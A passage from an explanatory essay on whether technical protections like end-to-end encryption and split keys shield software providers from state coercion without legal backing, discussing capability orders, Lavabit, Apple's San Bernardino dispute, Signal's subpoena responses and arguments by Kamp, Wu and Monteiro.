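# Whether technical protections against state coercion of software providers hold without legal and political backing

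## How a state puts pressure on a software provider, and what a technical protection changes

A software provider is the company, foundation or group that writes, signs, hosts or distributes software. Providers hold stored messages and files, records of who contacted whom, and the power to alter programs already running on other people's phones, all of which governments want. State coercion is government pressure, backed by penalties, on a provider to act against its users or its own rules. It may be lawful or unlawful.

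Providers and their users have two kinds of defence against state pressure. A technical protection is a design that removes or splits the provider's ability to do what a state might demand. The most familiar is end-to-end encryption, in which only the users' devices hold the keys, so the provider cannot read the content. A legal protection is a statute, constitutional right, court ruling or treaty that limits what a state may demand. Some people argue that technical protections fail suddenly without legal and political backing. To assess that argument, it helps to know how states put pressure on providers and which of those methods a design change can defeat.

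### Why police and courts want access

Courts made third parties help with investigations long before smartphones. In 1977 the US Supreme Court held that a court could order a telephone company to help install a pen register, a device that records the numbers a phone dials. *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), a National Academies report by a committee of US scientific and legal experts, traces the issue from that ruling to the disputes over locked iPhones. For years, investigators likewise obtained messages from online services by taking a court order to the provider.

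That route closed wherever only users held the keys. The National Academies explain that vendors had extended encryption quickly, partly to distance themselves from the US surveillance programs that Edward Snowden disclosed. James Comey, then director of the FBI, complained in 2014 that investigators had the legal authority to intercept communications but "often lack the technical ability to do so". Police officials say they want the access back because encryption is now on by default in common products, terrorists and foreign rivals use it, more and more evidence is digital, and other sources of that evidence are often poor substitutes.

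States have serious reasons for seeking access to encrypted data. A judge who signs a warrant in a kidnapping case has already weighed the suspect's privacy against the need for evidence, but the warrant has no effect on data that only the suspect can decrypt. The Internet Society opposes mandated access, yet its *Solving Crime Without Breaking Encryption* (2026) accepts that police face growing difficulty in finding and reaching evidence. The paper argues that police also have more data than ever, such as location history, transaction logs and metadata (the record of who contacted whom and when), and that they can search seized phones or work undercover. This argument is good for many cases but weaker for some. In an extortion case, for example, metadata can show that two people were in touch at a given hour, but the wording of the threat is much of the proof. The National Academies, without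 taking a side, conclude that any access mechanism weakens security to some degree and that its absence hampers investigations to some degree.

The same legal instruments also reach people few would call criminals. US prosecutors rely heavily on the grand jury subpoena, a demand for documents or testimony issued under the authority of a panel of citizens. According to Just Security, prosecutors can issue one without showing probable cause, and refusing to comply can bring civil and criminal penalties, though a judge can cancel an unreasonable subpoena. In November 2026 four social media users sued over subpoenas that sought their identities from Bluesky, X and Meta. According to the ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026), the government wanted to unmask people who had criticised its immigration enforcement. A provider's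 engineers cannot build a system that complies with fraud subpoenas but refuses political ones, because both take the same legal form.

### The forms that pressure takes

The National Academies committee listed four options for a government that wants readable content:

- pass no new law, and rely on existing tactics such as seizing a phone while it is unlocked;
- give police more money, training and tools, including tools for "lawful hacking", which means breaking into a suspect's device under a warrant;
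- require vendors and providers by law to give access, and leave the method to them;
- require one particular method by law.

Only the last two put a new duty on the provider. The list was a set of options for American legislators and is a fair starting point, but governments also put pressure on providers in ways other than passing encryption laws.

The simplest form of pressure is an order to hand over data the provider already holds. In early 2025 the FBI served Microsoft with a warrant in a fraud investigation in Guam. Microsoft supplied the recovery keys for three laptops protected by BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, because it had copies on its servers. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*, the company receives about twenty such requests a year and often cannot help because the user never backed up a key to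 its servers.

A capability order goes further than an order for data already held, because it legally requires a provider to build or keep the ability to give access. In the United Kingdom it is called a technical capability notice. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government require technology companies to change their services so that surveillance becomes possible, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (2026). The changes can include removing or weakening encryption, and the company is not allowed to reveal that it has received a notice, as the civil liberties group Liberty (2026) explains. In November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, made the government confirm that it had served a notice on Apple, but the contents are still secret.

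Some demands do not fit neatly into either form. After the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI wanted Apple to write and sign software that would unlock one attacker's phone. Apple did not have the data, and the FBI was not asking for a permanent capability. The FBI dropped the request after another firm opened the phone.

A government can also set conditions that a company must meet to stay in its market. Russia requires companies to keep Russian users' personal data on servers inside the country, and it blocked LinkedIn in November 2016 for not complying. The National Academies mention in passing that a country could demand access to encrypted phones as a condition of the same kind.

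States sometimes put pressure on a person instead of a company. French judges placed Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, under formal investigation in August 2024, in part because the service had refused to give investigators information. The American committee considered a new offence of supplying encryption products for criminal purposes but decided against it because it thought existing laws on aiding and abetting probably covered such conduct. An individual developer may therefore still face prosecution under those laws.

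A state can also bypass the provider and pressure an intermediary, a third party that the software needs to reach its users, such as an app store, host, network operator or payment firm. In April 2024 China's internet regulator ordered Apple to remove WhatsApp from its Chinese app store, and Apple complied. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had no chance to refuse because the order went to Apple.

Last, an official may informally ask a provider to act. In late 2010 the staff of Joe Lieberman, who chaired the US Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon about its hosting of WikiLeaks, which had begun to publish American diplomatic cables. Amazon dropped the site, saying it had breached the terms of service. Nobody outside the company can tell how much this contact influenced the decision. An informal request carries no explicit penalty, so it counts as coercion only where the provider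 has reason to fear one. It also leaves no order for a court to review.

### What a provider controls

Each of these forms works by getting hold of something in the provider's hands, and most providers have five such things.

Apple offers two settings for iCloud, its online storage. Under the default, Apple keeps the encryption keys in its own data centres and can help a customer who is locked out. Under the optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, most keys stay on the customer's devices. Apple's messages are end-to-end encrypted, but if a customer on the default setting uses both iCloud Backup and Messages in iCloud, the backup includes a copy of the message key. Apple's *iCloud data security overview* states that the company holds the keys to that backup. The National Academies draw the general rule that if a vendor can recover data without the user's passcode, it can recover the data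 for the police as well.

A provider also runs servers that store and pass on content, and keeps user accounts with names, phone numbers and connection times. It can search, preserve or suspend an account whatever encryption it uses.

A software provider signs and delivers new versions of its software through its update channel. Devices accept whatever the provider's master key has signed, so the provider can alter the software in any way it likes. The National Academies describe internal controls that keep any one employee from releasing an update alone. Attackers have also exploited the update channel. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) recounts the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, in which intruders hid a backdoor inside an official, signed update and exposed thousands of organisations.

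The provider also decides whether to offer a service in a country, as Apple did when it withdrew a protected feature from British customers.

### End-to-end encryption and decentralised control

In end-to-end encryption, each device creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the secret key opens it, so the server carries text that it cannot read. The Signal protocol, which WhatsApp also uses, changes keys after every message, so someone who steals today's key cannot open last month's conversation. The provider usually still controls the directory server. As *DKVE* (2026) notes, people typically obtain each other's public keys from this server, and whoever runs it could in principle hand out a false key.

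In November 2026 Google DeepMind released machine-checked proofs about libsignal, the program library behind Signal, covering an attacker who controls both the network and the servers. According to the anoni.net community's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), the proofs take the basic cryptographic functions as given and assume that both people already have each other's genuine keys. They cover only version 0.105.4, and leave out group chats and the code that generates keys. A government that wants the messages therefore has little reason to attack the encryption, and would do better to target the key directory, the phone, or a later version of the library.

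Decentralised control means that no single person or firm can change, stop or read a system alone. One method splits a key into shares. In the National Academies' example, any three of five shares rebuild the key, but two are useless. Another method removes the central server. *Ember* (2026) describes a messenger in which phones connect directly to one another, so there is no message server for a court to search. Even this design assumes that the phone's operating system, which someone else writes, is trustworthy.

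### One order under three designs

Suppose a small company runs a messaging service called Larkpost. Police are investigating an extortion, and a court orders the company to hand over the messages that two customers, Ana and Ben, exchanged in March, along with their account records. Each row below applies this same order to a different design of the service.

| Design | March messages | Account records | What a further order could make it change |
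|---|---|---|---|
| Larkpost holds the keys | All, readable | Yes | Very little needs changing; perhaps store messages for longer |
| Ana and Ben hold the keys | None readable | Yes | Send out a new version that copies messages from the phone; hand out false keys; collect more records; drop the encryption |
| Five organisations each hold a share of the key to stored messages and of the update key; any three suffice | None from Larkpost alone; all if three holders cooperate | Yes | Larkpost alone: the records it collects. Three holders together: the software itself |

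In the first design the order succeeds on the day it arrives, as it did with Microsoft's stored BitLocker keys.

The second design defeats the order for March but leaves the column on the right, which is what a capability order targets. Larkpost cannot read the messages today, but it still signs the software that displays them. A new version could send copies of messages to the police from then on, and could also upload old messages still stored on the phones. User-held keys therefore protect fully against a demand for data the provider holds, but only partly against a demand to change the product.

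Every entry in the account records column is "yes" because encrypting content does not protect those records. A provider has to decide separately not to collect them, as Signal did. When a US grand jury subpoena named 37 phone numbers, Signal (2026) found that seven had no account and that it had no information on another 24 for the period in question. For the remaining six, it supplied the requested account creation and last connection times. A second subpoena, in October 2026, named four numbers. One had an account, and Signal gave its creation time and the date of its last connection, but not the hour, which it does not store.

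The protection offered by the third design depends on who the five holders are. If three of them are in one country, that country's courts can assemble the key, and the arrangement is effectively the same as the first design. The American key escrow proposals of the 1990s, under which the authorities would have held spare keys to encrypted communications, split those keys between separate government agencies. That protects against a corrupt official but not against the government itself.

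Spreading the holders across countries helps, but requiring more of them to act together makes the service easier to block. Say there are *n* holders and *t* of them must act together. A state must coerce *t* holders to read messages or force out a new version, but only *n* − *t* + 1 to stop the rest from doing anything, because that leaves fewer than *t* free. With three of five, both numbers are three. If Larkpost raises the threshold to four, a state must coerce four holders to read anything, but only two to block every update, including security fixes, and lock customers out of their own stored messages. Lowering the threshold to two reverses the problem. For a fixed *n*, raising one number lowers the other, because they always add up to *n* + 1.

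## The argument that technical protection needs legal and political backing

When only Ana and Ben hold the keys, Larkpost cannot hand over their March messages, but a court can still order it to release a new version of its software that copies their later messages. The argument that technical protection needs legal and political backing starts from this gap in protection and depends on a distinction between weak and brittle protections.

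### Weak and brittle

A weak protection fails against the attacks its designers foresaw. In September 2006 someone had a line of code removed from the Debian operating system's version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The Danish programmer Poul-Henning Kamp recalls in *More Encryption Is Not the Solution* (2013) that the change left only about 32,000 possible starting points for generating keys, and that two years passed before anyone realised it. A computer can try all 32,000 very quickly, so an attacker could guess the keys, which encryption is meant to prevent.

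A brittle protection holds fully against the attacks foreseen, but fails abruptly when someone puts pressure on a dependency, meaning something the protection relies on that a person or firm within a state's reach controls. Before its dispute with Apple, the FBI obtained an order compelling an email provider to hand over the private keys that secured its customers' connections. The legal scholar Artur Pericles Lima Monteiro (2026) explains in *Security Is Not Enough* that the FBI wanted the keys to place itself in the middle of the traffic, and that its target was Edward Snowden. The encryption was still as hard to break as before the order, but anyone with the keys had no need to break it.

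Longer keys and better randomness fix a weak design, but they would not have protected that email provider. Brittleness is also harder to find in advance than weakness, because outside researchers can test a cipher for years, while a dependency may show no problem until an order arrives.

### The argument in four premises

1. A technical protection works by removing the provider's ability to comply.
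2. Every such protection has dependencies within some state's reach.
3. Pressing on a dependency can cost a state less than defeating the mathematics.
4. Law and politics can raise that cost.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to support the conclusion that technical protection alone is brittle. Premise 4 supports the practical advice that usually comes with that conclusion, which is to seek help from courts and legislatures as well as from engineers. A reader can therefore accept the conclusion but doubt that politics will help.

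A state that wants someone's messages will normally take the route that requires the least money, time, legal risk and political embarrassment. Suppose that, with all of these converted to dollars, breaking the encryption would cost $1 billion and forcing a change to the software would cost $1 million. Doubling the strength of the encryption would still leave the state a $1 million route, but a law that makes the forced change harder would raise that figure.

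Figures from the Snowden period suggest that vendors can be a cheap way for a state to get around encryption. Rogaway's *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015) reports that the 2013 budget of the US National Security Agency (NSA) had $1 billion for "cryptanalysis and exploitation services". *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024), by Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, repeats the allegation that the NSA paid the security firm RSA $10 million to add a vulnerability to encryption software that RSA sold. If the allegation is true, the help of one important vendor cost about 1% of that budget line. The comparison is loose, because the budget line covered many targets and RSA was allegedly paid, not coerced.

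### Code as regulation, and the regulation of code

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularized the idea that "code is law". Software limits what people can do, and those limits can have the same effect as a legal rule. Lessig compared this to an office building, whose size and weight prevent its theft as effectively as a law against larceny. Similarly, an app that cannot reveal messages restricts the police as a legal rule would.

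However, a state can order programmers to change the rules they write in code. *Code v2* (Lessig, 2006) devotes one part to regulation by code and an earlier chapter to regulating code. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, considers software more fragile than other ways of regulating people, partly because it runs automatically, without human review of unintended results. For example, a phone installs any update with a valid signature, without the hesitation a clerk might show over a strange new instruction.

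Tim Wu, in *When Code Isn't Law* (2003), argues that the slogan "code is law" overlooks how people respond to laws they dislike. They can try to change the law, mainly by lobbying or litigation, or they can avoid it. Wu sees code as a way of avoiding law, and compares the programmer to a tax lawyer who finds a gap in the rules but has no power to rewrite them.

Wu illustrates the choice between obeying, evading and changing a law with a driver who values speeding at $50. A $500 ticket with a 20% chance of being caught costs $100 on average, so the driver obeys the limit. A $40 radar detector that removes all risk of a ticket leaves the driver $10 ahead. No single driver would fund a $100,000 campaign to repeal the speed limit. It would be worthwhile if 100,000 drivers paid $1 each, but drivers are hard to organise, and those who do not pay still benefit from the repeal. This largely explains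 why engineers worried about surveillance turn to encryption first. Anyone can install an encrypted messenger today, but passing a better surveillance law requires thousands of people to work for a benefit that everyone will share.

Avoidance is limited because, as Wu mentions in a footnote, the government can ban radar detectors, and some states do. A capability order is the equivalent measure against encryption.

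Wu's main case was file-sharing. Copyright owners had long enforced their rights against a small number of gatekeepers, such as publishers and broadcasters. File-sharing programs removed the gatekeepers and left the owners to pursue many individual listeners. He thought this worked because of two peculiar weaknesses in copyright law, its reliance on gatekeepers and the public's lack of guilt about copying music at home. Police access to messages has the first weakness, because it relied on providers, but it mostly lacks the second. Few people think a kidnapper has a right to keep messages from police who have a warrant, so a government that wants to restore police access can expect some public support.

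Jack Goldsmith and Wu later applied the point about gatekeepers to whole states in their book *Who Controls the Internet?*. In *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet*, Wu (2017) described the book as a chronicle of the early stages of the internet's challenge to law. The book argues that a government that cannot reach a foreign website can still pressure the network operators, payment firms and other intermediaries on its own territory. This argument is the main support for premise 2, because software normally reaches the public through several such firms.

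### Kamp's three essays

Kamp, a leading developer of the FreeBSD operating system, makes the case for politics more bluntly than any of the legal scholars. He wrote his 2013 essay soon after Snowden's disclosures, when many engineers were calling for more encryption. Under the heading "Politics Trumps Cryptography", he points out that states have police with guns and cryptographers do not, and that several countries, most notably the United Kingdom, let the police jail suspects until they reveal their keys. He adds that privacy has always had exceptions, such as prisoners, employees on duty and anyone a court has allowed the police to watch. He infers from this that a state which has decided someone should have no privacy will use whatever means it has.

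Kamp then describes what those means might be. Skype began as an encrypted network in which users' computers connected directly to each other. After Microsoft bought it, the company sent all conversations through its own servers, and human rights activists who had relied on Skype began to worry. Kamp mentions speculation that the NSA was behind the purchase and admits that nobody outside knows. The example holds even if the speculation is false, since a change of owner was enough to undo the design.

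In another scenario, a government tells cloud companies to choose the keys for their foreign connections from a secret list of 100 million. The keys would look random, and someone recording them would need about 12,000 connections to have a 50% chance of seeing one repeat.

In Kamp's best-known scenario, a state could tell operating system makers to collect the keys to encrypted disks and have them sent back to the vendor with the routine traffic for automatic updates. Kamp estimates that this would add 30 to 40 random-looking bytes, which is about right, since a strong modern key takes up 32. An officer could then ask the vendor for the key to any machine by its identification number, and the suspect would never know. This is a pure case of premise 3, because nobody attacks the encryption.

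Kamp's confidence that "nobody would notice" is the weak point. Researchers analyze updates, employees leak information, and software transparency, meaning public records of every released version, exists to expose this sort of change. The scenario also assumes a law that lets the state give such an order and keep the vendor quiet. Where the law forbids either, coercion becomes harder, as premise 4 implies.

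In 2013 Kamp favored political remedies. One was to give privacy the same protection in trade agreements as property, with economic retaliation against countries that spy on their partners' citizens. He thought the only certain remedy was for voters everywhere to elect politicians who would dismantle the spying agencies, but he called this the least likely. He accepted that activists, diplomats and spies would always need encryption but did not think it could save the privacy of ordinary people.

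Kamp, in *More Encryption Means Less Privacy* (2016), goes further and argues that encryption can reduce privacy. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, had declared pervasive monitoring an attack that protocols should resist where possible. Kamp read this as a claim to absolute privacy, even against a court order, and pointed out that no legal system recognises such a right. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, protects people against unreasonable searches but also sets out how a judge may authorise a search. If politicians cannot break the encryption of one criminal, he argued, they will break it for everybody. He thought engineers had forgotten a rule known to the army and the police, that you should leave opponents an easier option than destroying you.

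The record since then is mixed. According to figures Monteiro cites, the share of internet traffic protected by TLS, the standard web encryption protocol, rose from 40% in 2016 to 80% in 2019, and Congress passed no law in those years to break it. The UK Parliament, however, passed the Investigatory Powers Act in the year of Kamp's essay, and that act later became the basis for the notice to Apple. Strong encryption does seem to provoke some governments, but it has spread so widely that it has become hard to undo.

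By 2024 Kamp was offering a compromise. Kamp, in *Civics is Boring. So, Let's Encrypt Something!*, wrote it while the founder of Telegram was under arrest in France. He compares judges to "superusers", the computer accounts with permission to override all others, and sees services built so that nobody can obey a court order as a direct challenge to that role. His plan works roughly as follows:

- A website can declare, with a certificate from a recognised authority, that it will handle court orders about its traffic. Connections to it can use encryption of any strength.
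- Connections to other sites use keys with only *N* unknown bits, few enough for the police to find the key by trying every possibility. Legislators choose *N*.
- Users may choose stronger encryption anyway. If a court later wants the content, it can jail the accused until someone decrypts it, until the maximum sentence for the charged crime has passed, or until the court decides otherwise.
- Forcing or tricking people into stronger encryption than they want becomes a crime.

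The jail rule fixes a problem with ordinary key-disclosure laws, under which a guilty suspect may prefer a short sentence for silence to a long one for the crime. The limit on key length creates a worse problem, because every bit removed halves the work of breaking the encryption for criminals and foreign intelligence services as well as the police. Kamp's plan would in effect replace a brittle protection with a weak one on every site that lacks a certificate. He did not expect anyone to adopt it.

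Kamp's position is also more radical than the four premises require. They suggest adding legal protection to strong encryption, but Kamp would largely rely on law instead, at least for ordinary people, which leaves them with little protection if the law is used against them.

### The cypherpunk reply

The cypherpunks, a movement of programmers and activists that formed around a mailing list in the late 1980s, drew the opposite lesson from the power of the state. According to a sympathetic account by Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, they believed above all that cryptography could protect individuals against power, and they hoped to change society by writing the right code. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, based this hope on the fact that "it is easier to encrypt information than it is to decrypt it." Snowden adapted Thomas Jefferson's line about binding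 men with the chains of the Constitution, replacing the Constitution with cryptography.

Rogaway once thought this rhetoric promised too much. He changed his mind because the best cypherpunks understood insecure operating systems, malware and poor usability better than he did and still thought cryptography could be transformative. So their case does not rest on overlooking these problems. It consists of three claims, each aimed at a different premise.

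**Published code persists.** This is an objection to premise 2, that every protection has dependencies within some state's reach. PGP, an email encryption program, does not need a company to run it. Even if a government threatens PGP's author, it cannot recall the copies people already have.

In *Fog of CryptoWar*, Logan (2017) sides with the cypherpunks but rejects the usual argument that technical protection is enough on its own, which is that nobody can ban mathematics. Logan argues that this confuses knowing about cryptography with using it. Speed limits do not stop anyone from thinking about driving fast, and they work tolerably well although many drivers break them. In *Code Is Not Speech*, Golumbia (2016) also rejects the idea that being made of code puts something beyond government regulation.

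Whittaker's history suggests that encryption software can survive without protecting most people. PGP survived, but the large email providers never built it into their standard service, so most people never used it. Companies quickly adopted encryption for card payments but left private messages readable. She gives the example of Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who went to prison after helping her daughter get an abortion. Facebook messages that Meta could read and turned over to the police were key evidence.

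Premise 2 is nevertheless too strong. Some software has no provider for a state to coerce, so the state must go after users one at a time, which is slow and unpopular. The premise is much easier to defend if it is limited to services that ordinary people use in large numbers, since those need companies, app stores and phones.

**Encryption makes mass surveillance harder.** This objection concerns premise 3, on the relative difficulty of pressing on a dependency. Without encryption, an agency that taps a cable can read everything passing through it. With encryption, it must choose a person and then seize a phone, hack it or serve an order. Monteiro reports that the security researchers Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau made a related point in 2014, that hacking individual devices is much harder across a large population than using a weakness built into everyone's system.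 On this view, a protection can fail for one suspect and still protect millions of other people.

This seems to be the best of the three claims, and it corrects a habit of treating any successful order as a total defeat. It holds if the state needs another seizure or warrant for each new target, but it is weaker if one order to one provider changes the software on every phone, because the state can then add targets with almost no extra effort. Encrypting content also leaves other records easy to collect. While investigating a group that robbed banks in Arizona and Colorado in 2010, the FBI obtained phone-tower records covering 149,999 people to find numbers that appeared near all the crime scenes.

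**Laws change faster than protocols.** This objection is to premise 4, that law and politics can make coercion harder. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the founding paper of public-key cryptography in 1976, and it has outlasted many governments. Wu quotes a policy analyst who thought technical people would do better "writing code than being part of the political process". In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, a contributor to a debate about Lessig's work makes the same complaint on economic grounds, arguing that the bills Lessig and his allies supported on net neutrality and copyright all failed, and that interest groups capture internet regulators as they capture others. Monteiro agrees with the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that there will be no permanent settlement, because one legislature's decision about encryption does not bind the next.

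The claim that technical protections outlast laws is misleading about software products, although it is right about the underlying mathematics. A published protocol may last for fifty years, but the app that uses it may change every few weeks, and a new owner can redesign it, as Microsoft did with Skype. Laws usually change more slowly than apps. US export controls on strong encryption, for example, survived until 1999.

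Politics has also protected encryption at least once. The main American key escrow proposal of the 1990s was the Clipper Chip, which encrypted phone calls. The US government planned to make the chip a standard through its own purchases, and the Justice Department alone bought 9,000 phone devices that used it. Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users evade the spare-key system, but Monteiro stresses that nobody found one that exposed the encrypted calls. Organised opposition stopped Clipper. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against it, and companies warned that foreign customers would not buy products that the US government could open. Clipper is good evidence for Premise 4, which is only that politics *can* raise the cost, but it does not guarantee that opposition will succeed again.

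### Whether security is a sufficient reason

Premise 1 describes a technical protection only as an obstacle to the provider's compliance. Many defenders of encryption would call that too narrow, because the same design also keeps out thieves and foreign spies. Over the past decade they have used this fact to recast the debate as weighing one kind of security against another, rather than privacy against security. They argue that criminals could also use any access built for the police. Landau did much to develop this argument, which has won encryption some allies in intelligence agencies.

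Monteiro thinks the argument is sound but incomplete. It shows that current access schemes are dangerous, and researchers of all views agree that none is ready for use on billions of phones. But it gives no reason to reject a scheme that is secure enough. He tests the argument on a design by the computer scientist Stefan Savage, in which a phone stores its own spare key. To get the key, police must physically hold the phone for a set period, obtain the manufacturer's help and accept that the phone will display a notice of the attempt.

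If this design adds some risk, a legislature could compensate by allowing phone searches only for serious felonies, which would mean fewer searches and fewer opportunities for abuse. Or it could combine the design with a ban on police purchases of commercial hacking tools, which more than 2,000 US agencies have bought. Those purchases support a market that rewards people for keeping software flaws secret. If the ban weakened that market and more flaws were repaired, phones might become safer overall, even though every phone now had a built-in way for the state to open it. Someone who cares only about security would have to call this an improvement in privacy. Monteiro does not claim that phones would become safer overall, but he argues that most opponents would object even if they did.

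He finds the same unstated concern in the reaction to Apple's 2021 plan, later abandoned, to check photos on users' devices for child abuse images before they reached iCloud. Leading critics listed many technical risks but did not show that the plan was less secure than scanning photos on a server, which other companies already did. Their deepest objection was to searching everyone's data, all the time, without suspicion.

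Monteiro says the debate needs a fuller account of privacy but does not supply one. This matters because legal protection that rests only on today's technical risks could disappear once engineers reduce them. Anyone who relies on premise 4 therefore needs a reason for limiting the state that would still apply to a well-designed access system. The most promising reason in his article is the one Apple's critics gave, that a state should not build the means of searching everybody in order to search a few.

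### Technical protection as a way around legitimate rules

Another objection is that law perhaps should not always protect technical measures, even if it could. Wu observed in 2003 that code lets people with technical skill escape a law's burdens while still benefiting from everyone else's obedience. Companies can do the same.

Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) builds on Wu's distinction to show how privacy techniques can help companies avoid regulation. In 2018 Google and Mastercard arranged to match online advertising with purchases in shops, using an encryption method that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Google said that neither side could see the other's identifiable data, which supports an argument that privacy law no longer applies to the exchange. In 2021 Google told European legislators that privacy techniques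 such as federated learning, which trains an AI model on users' own devices, would make it hard to give regulators the direct access to datasets that a draft of the EU's AI Act required. Even end-to-end encrypted messaging saves a company the expense of answering subpoenas. Yew and Judge say that regulators who look only at the privacy benefits will miss this effect, though they do not say that the protections are fake.

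The objection weakens any blanket version of premise 4. A company protecting dissidents and one avoiding an audit can both say "We cannot comply," and a law that protected every such design would protect both. One useful question is whether the provider has given up its own use of the data. Signal cannot read its users' messages for any purpose, but Google still learned which advertisements led to sales, which was the commercial point of the exchange. Rogaway gives an even clearer case, in which encryption shifts power from the user to the company: a film company streams encrypted films to a customer whose device contains the key but prevents her from accessing it.

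That question helps a legislature separate many of the corporate cases, but it does not settle the case of the extortion messages. Larkpost had honest reasons for giving up its own access to what Ana and Ben wrote, but the police still have a valid warrant they cannot carry out.

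## When "we cannot comply" works as a defence

Premise 1 of the argument is that a technical protection works by removing the provider's ability to comply. But "we cannot comply" can mean at least three things. When Larkpost's lawyer answers the order for Ana and Ben's March messages, she may mean that Larkpost does not hold them in readable form (the no-data claim). She may mean that Larkpost could get them only by building something new, such as a version of the app that copies messages from the phone (the no-tool claim). Or she may mean that no law lets a court order Larkpost to build it (the no-duty claim). Engineers' design choices determine whether the no-data and no-tool claims are true, but the no-duty claim depends on statutes and judges.

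Lawyers often make all three claims at once, which hides how much each one contributes. A few American cases separate them fairly well.

### What Signal handed over

Signal relies on the no-data claim. Signal's *Government Requests* lists eight demands published since 2016. The earliest was a subpoena from a federal grand jury in Virginia about two phone numbers. The ACLU (2016) represented Signal's developer, then called Open Whisper Systems, and wrote the reply. One number had no account, and the results for the other were as follows.

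| What the subpoena demanded | What Signal produced |
|---|---|
| Account history | The time the user opened the account and the date it last connected |
| Subscriber's name, postal addresses and email addresses | Nothing |
| Method of payment | Nothing |
| Internet (IP) addresses, at registration and since | Nothing |
| Toll records, meaning who contacted whom | Nothing |
| Upstream and downstream providers | Nothing |
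| Other accounts linked through browser cookies | Nothing |

Signal (2016) added that it stores nothing about a user's contacts or groups, not even the number of groups someone has joined. A 2021 search warrant from Santa Clara County, California, asked for a user's correspondence, contacts, groups and call records, and Signal (2021) again had only the two timestamps. In another case, prosecutors passed on a request from Luxembourg that identified the user by profile name. Kaufman and Granick (2021) replied for Signal in *Response to Order Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2703(d) & 3512* that it had no matching records, because it finds accounts by phone number and cannot see profile names.

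Prosecutors seem to have learned from this. The subpoena about 37 numbers that Signal published in March 2026 requested only the two timestamps. But according to the anoni.net community, the one from October 2026 came with standard instructions, apparently written for banks, that also sought images of cheques and deposit slips.

Law still played a part in these cases. The ACLU objected in 2016 that investigators need a court order or a warrant, not just a subpoena, for some of the fields in the table. The objection made no difference to Signal, which had nothing in those fields, but it would have mattered to a provider that kept logs. Signal also needed lawyers to make the demands public. The Virginia court forbade it to mention the subpoena for a year, and lifted most of the ban only after the ACLU argued that the ban was unconstitutional. In Santa Clara County the judge approved four non-disclosure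 orders in a row, and the court never scheduled a hearing on Signal's motion to publish.

Signal's no-data claim also depends partly on policy. Its servers have to see a phone's internet address to reply to it, but Signal chooses not to keep those addresses. If a law made providers keep them, or an order made Signal start recording them for one account, Signal would have addresses to hand over, even with its encryption unchanged.

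### Lavabit's key

Lavabit was a small Texas email service with about 400,000 customers. The FBI wanted its keys while pursuing Edward Snowden. The case began in June 2013, when a court ordered Lavabit to let the FBI record the metadata of one customer's email from then on.

Lavabit could reasonably say it was unable to hand over paying customers' old messages, because it stored them in a form that only the customers' passwords could unlock. It could not say the same of mail in transit, because private keys on its own servers protected the connections, and the same keys served every customer. When the owner, Ladar Levison, resisted the recording order, the government obtained a warrant for the keys. He delivered them as a printout in type too small to read. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy, which he did two days later. He closed the service the next day, 8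 August 2013.

A federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014 without deciding whether the government may demand keys that protect every customer, because Levison had not properly raised that objection in the lower court. Levison was at least as unwilling to help as Signal, but he still had keys to surrender. Lavabit later filed a brief supporting Apple in its dispute with the FBI.

### The software the FBI wanted from Apple

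Apple's dispute tested the no-tool claim. The FBI had an iPhone 5c that had belonged to the employer of one of the San Bernardino attackers, a warrant to search it, and the employer's consent. It did not have the passcode, and the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*, which Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed on 16 February 2016, required Apple to help in three ways:

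- disable the erase function;
- let the FBI submit guesses electronically, with no need for anyone to tap them in;
- remove any delay between guesses that the software added.

These changes would have left the encryption intact but made guessing the passcode practical. With ten tries at a four-digit passcode, the FBI had a 0.1% chance of success if the digits were random. Without the limit, if each guess took a tenth of a second, a computer could try all 10,000 combinations in about 17 minutes and all six-digit passcodes in about 28 hours.

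The order was narrow in several respects. Apple could write the software to run only on this phone, from temporary memory, without changing the stored data. It could keep the phone at its own premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely, and it could tell the government what the work cost. It also had five business days to object that the order was unreasonably burdensome.

Saying that it had no such software gave Apple little defence, because the order required Apple to write it. Apple asked the court to cancel the order. It argued that the code would create a back door to all such phones that others could exploit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. Taken literally, this overstates the danger, since a file tied to one phone's identifier would not load on another. The argument is stronger when applied to later orders. Once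 Apple had written the software, it could no longer say that it had no tool, and adapting it to a second phone would take far less work than writing it. About a dozen other cases over locked Apple devices were already pending.

No court ruled on Apple's objection. In its application, the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, the U.S. Department of Justice told Judge Pym that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to help. On 21 March, the day before the scheduled hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to open the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data, and on 29 March Judge Pym cancelled her order.

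### The All Writs Act and the New York ruling

Judge Pym's order was based on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Congress wrote it to fill gaps, so that courts could act on problems legislators had not foreseen. In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to approve an order requiring a telephone company to help with a pen register.

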